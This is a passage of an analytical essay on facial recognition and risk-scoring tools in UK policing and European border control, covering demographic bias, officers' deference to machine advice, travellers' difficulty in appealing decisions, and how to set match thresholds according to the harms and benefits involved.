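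The Home Office defends the system by citing the two human checks and the rule on corroboration, and police have reissued their guidance to remind users of both. A biased candidate list would rarely lead to a wrongful arrest if everyone followed this guidance, but inspectors found that some investigators did not. In Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, police and crime commissioners say there is no evidence that anyone has come to harm, but that this is "more by luck than design".

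A replacement algorithm could do more than another reminder. The Home Office says it can run the new one accurately at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance. But in the test of the current algorithm, the differences at a threshold of 0.85 were also too small to count as significant, even though the false positive rate was 1.2% for black women and zero for white women. A difference of that size would still affect people over many thousands of searches.

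### Is it wrong to defer to the machine?

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an officer who follows a machine against the evidence may wrong the person affected even if the machine is right. They base this on a distinction between two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, officials fail to look at evidence they could easily check, which is ordinary negligence. In the strong form, they see evidence against the machine's advice but follow the advice anyway, because they trust the machine more than the evidence or their own judgment.

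They illustrate the strong form with an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI advice. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with advice, the pathologists adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own earlier assessment. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse.

The moral argument starts from the debate about autonomous weapons, where supporters of human control over lethal force often say that it respects the dignity of the people who may be killed, because a person, unlike a machine, can recognise what is at stake. Jovchevski and colleagues infer that this person must make a real judgment. An official should be able to justify a grave decision with reasons specific to the case. Saying that the system is usually right is not enough, because the official's job is to check whether it is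 right in that case.

They even consider an error caused by this kind of deference more troubling than the same error made by a machine with full authority to decide. One reason to agree is that the public was promised a safeguard that did not exist, whereas a person affected by a fully automatic decision at least knows that nobody considered their case.

The strongest objection to requiring officers to exercise their own judgment is that it could cause more mistakes. In Carragher and Hancock's face-matching experiment, the simulated system was right 97.6% of the time and unaided participants about 75%. If their errors were independent, the system would be right in 93% of the cases where the two disagreed. A reviewer who always preferred his own answer would therefore make many more mistakes than the system alone, and an innocent person might reasonably prefer the system's answer to the reviewer's.

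Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, especially when a system clearly outperforms people at something they cannot check in a reasonable amount of time. A system's track record is also evidence about the individual case. If a system is very reliable with clear photographs, that is a reason to believe a match it makes from a clear photograph, just as a laboratory's record is a reason to believe its DNA test.

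The duty to exercise judgment still applies despite this objection if judgment means more than trusting one's own eyesight. A reviewer can accept that the machine compares faces better and still notice that the suspect has an alibi, such as being at work 100 miles away. The machine's result did not take the alibi into account, so its accuracy with faces is little help in deciding whether the alibi is true. The officer should then check the alibi rather than choose between the machine's result and his own impression of the faces.

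The case against deference is stronger for forecasts. A risk score may correctly show that people with a certain record often miss their hearings, but an official who detains a man on that basis alone ignores his own circumstances, such as a sick child nearby who may give him a strong reason to stay. How much risk justifies detention is also a moral question, which even an accurate score does not settle.

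Jovchevski and colleagues suggest slowing officials down when there is time. "Reflection machines" would prompt users to think critically about a recommendation, while "defeaters" would warn them of a specific reason to doubt it. For example, a facial recognition system could warn the operator that the search image is blurred and that wrong matches are common at this score. The operator would then have something specific to check, but might learn to click past warnings that appear too often.

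### Challenging a decision at the border

Travellers and migrants often find it hard to challenge a mistake. They may not know that software flagged them, and the officer may not know why it did. Those who receive a reason may be unable to read it, or may have only a few days to find a lawyer in an unfamiliar country. Under the Schengen Borders Code, travellers refused entry can appeal, but the appeal does not suspend the refusal, so they may have to pursue it from abroad.

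Together, these obstacles can prevent most wrongly refused travellers from challenging the decision. If half of them learn that software played a part, half of those find a lawyer in time, and half of those obtain the records they need, only one in eight could make a proper challenge. The agency would hear little about the other mistakes and might take the small number of successful appeals as a sign that its system works.

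Imbrosio Filho (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in European Border Policing*, draws on the legal scholar Brouwer's argument that opaque algorithms can undermine the right to an effective remedy. He also cites field research that found little transparency about how EUROSUR, the EU's border surveillance system, calculates risk scores. He is also concerned that authorities link visa, asylum and passenger records, because a mistake about a traveller in one database could spread to others and may remain there after the original record is corrected.

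His article is a legal analysis without fieldwork, so it is more useful for understanding why challenges are difficult than how often they fail. He also writes that facial recognition systems at some checkpoints wrongly rejected over 20% of African and Middle Eastern travellers. This figure deserves little weight because he names neither the study nor the checkpoints.

Agencies have a serious reason to keep their scoring criteria secret. If smugglers learned that a last-minute ticket bought with cash raised a traveller's score, they would book earlier and pay by card. Human suspicion is not transparent either, since a border guard who doubts a traveller's story may be unable to explain why. Software can record which details raised the score, so a well-designed system could make decisions easier to challenge.

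That benefit depends on someone outside the agency seeing the record. An officer can often tell a traveller the fact behind a flag, such as a report that his passport was stolen, without revealing how the system weighs it. The traveller can then show that he recovered the passport and told the police. If disclosing the fact would endanger an investigation, an independent reviewer could examine the file for him.

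Independent review also fails if the agency withholds information the reviewer needs. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the regulator had learned of the bias in the police algorithm only the previous week, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Police chiefs had known about the bias for about 14 months. A traveller is much less likely than a national regulator to discover such a fault.

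### The cost of leaving the tools unused

Rejecting these tools would also harm people. An officer who dismisses a correct alert may let a violent man walk away, and a border guard who ignores a correct risk flag may miss a child travelling with a trafficker. The victims would probably never learn that a tool had flagged the case.

According to HMICFRS, retrospective facial recognition can be valuable and proportionate when officers use it appropriately. It helps identify missing people and dead bodies, and it reduces the need to publish pictures of suspects in the media. Media appeals carry risks for innocent people, since thousands of strangers may see the picture and name the wrong person. The Home Office says other ways of identifying missing or dead people may be inappropriate or ineffective.

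Leaving decisions to officers would not remove prejudice. Police at Copenhagen Airport had no facial recognition alert when they singled out passengers of African origin on a flight full of tourists. An algorithm's bias is at least easier to measure, because researchers can run thousands of searches under identical conditions. Its operators can also correct a setting for every force at once, although they can undo the correction just as quickly, as happened in November 2024.

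This argument supports using a tool only if it outperforms officers working without it. Forces have struggled to show that retrospective searches improve their performance, and a biased algorithm used by biased officers may produce worse results than either alone. The harms also extend beyond wrongful arrests. Eastern Eye reports that in Home Office surveys, black and mixed-ethnicity people were significantly more likely to avoid areas with live facial recognition.

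Some critics object more to how facial recognition is used than to the technology itself. Big Brother Watch says there may be a place for retrospective facial recognition if the law limits it in the same way as DNA and fingerprinting. The group opposes its continued use at settings that produce biased results, with few safeguards, on a database that includes millions of unlawfully held custody images.

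The right threshold also depends on what the police will do with a match. If acting on a correct match does good worth *B* and acting on a wrong one does harm worth *H*, police should act only when the chance *p* that the match is correct satisfies

$$p>\frac{H}{H+B}$$

When police are looking for a missing person, a wrong match may lead only to an awkward phone call. If finding the person would do 19 times as much good as an awkward call does harm, a 5% chance that the match is right is enough to justify calling. If police are considering an arrest, and holding an innocent person overnight does twice as much harm as catching the offender does good, they would need to be at least 67% sure they had the right person. They should also first take any less harmful step that could rule the suspect out, such as calling his employer.

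Police could therefore set a low threshold when searching for a missing person and a high one when a match may lead to an arrest. In the laboratory's test, the software found 99.9% of black men in the database at a threshold of 0.70 but only 83% at 0.90. The lower threshold would give a family a better chance of finding a missing man, but officers would have to avoid reusing the extra candidates as suspects in a criminal case.
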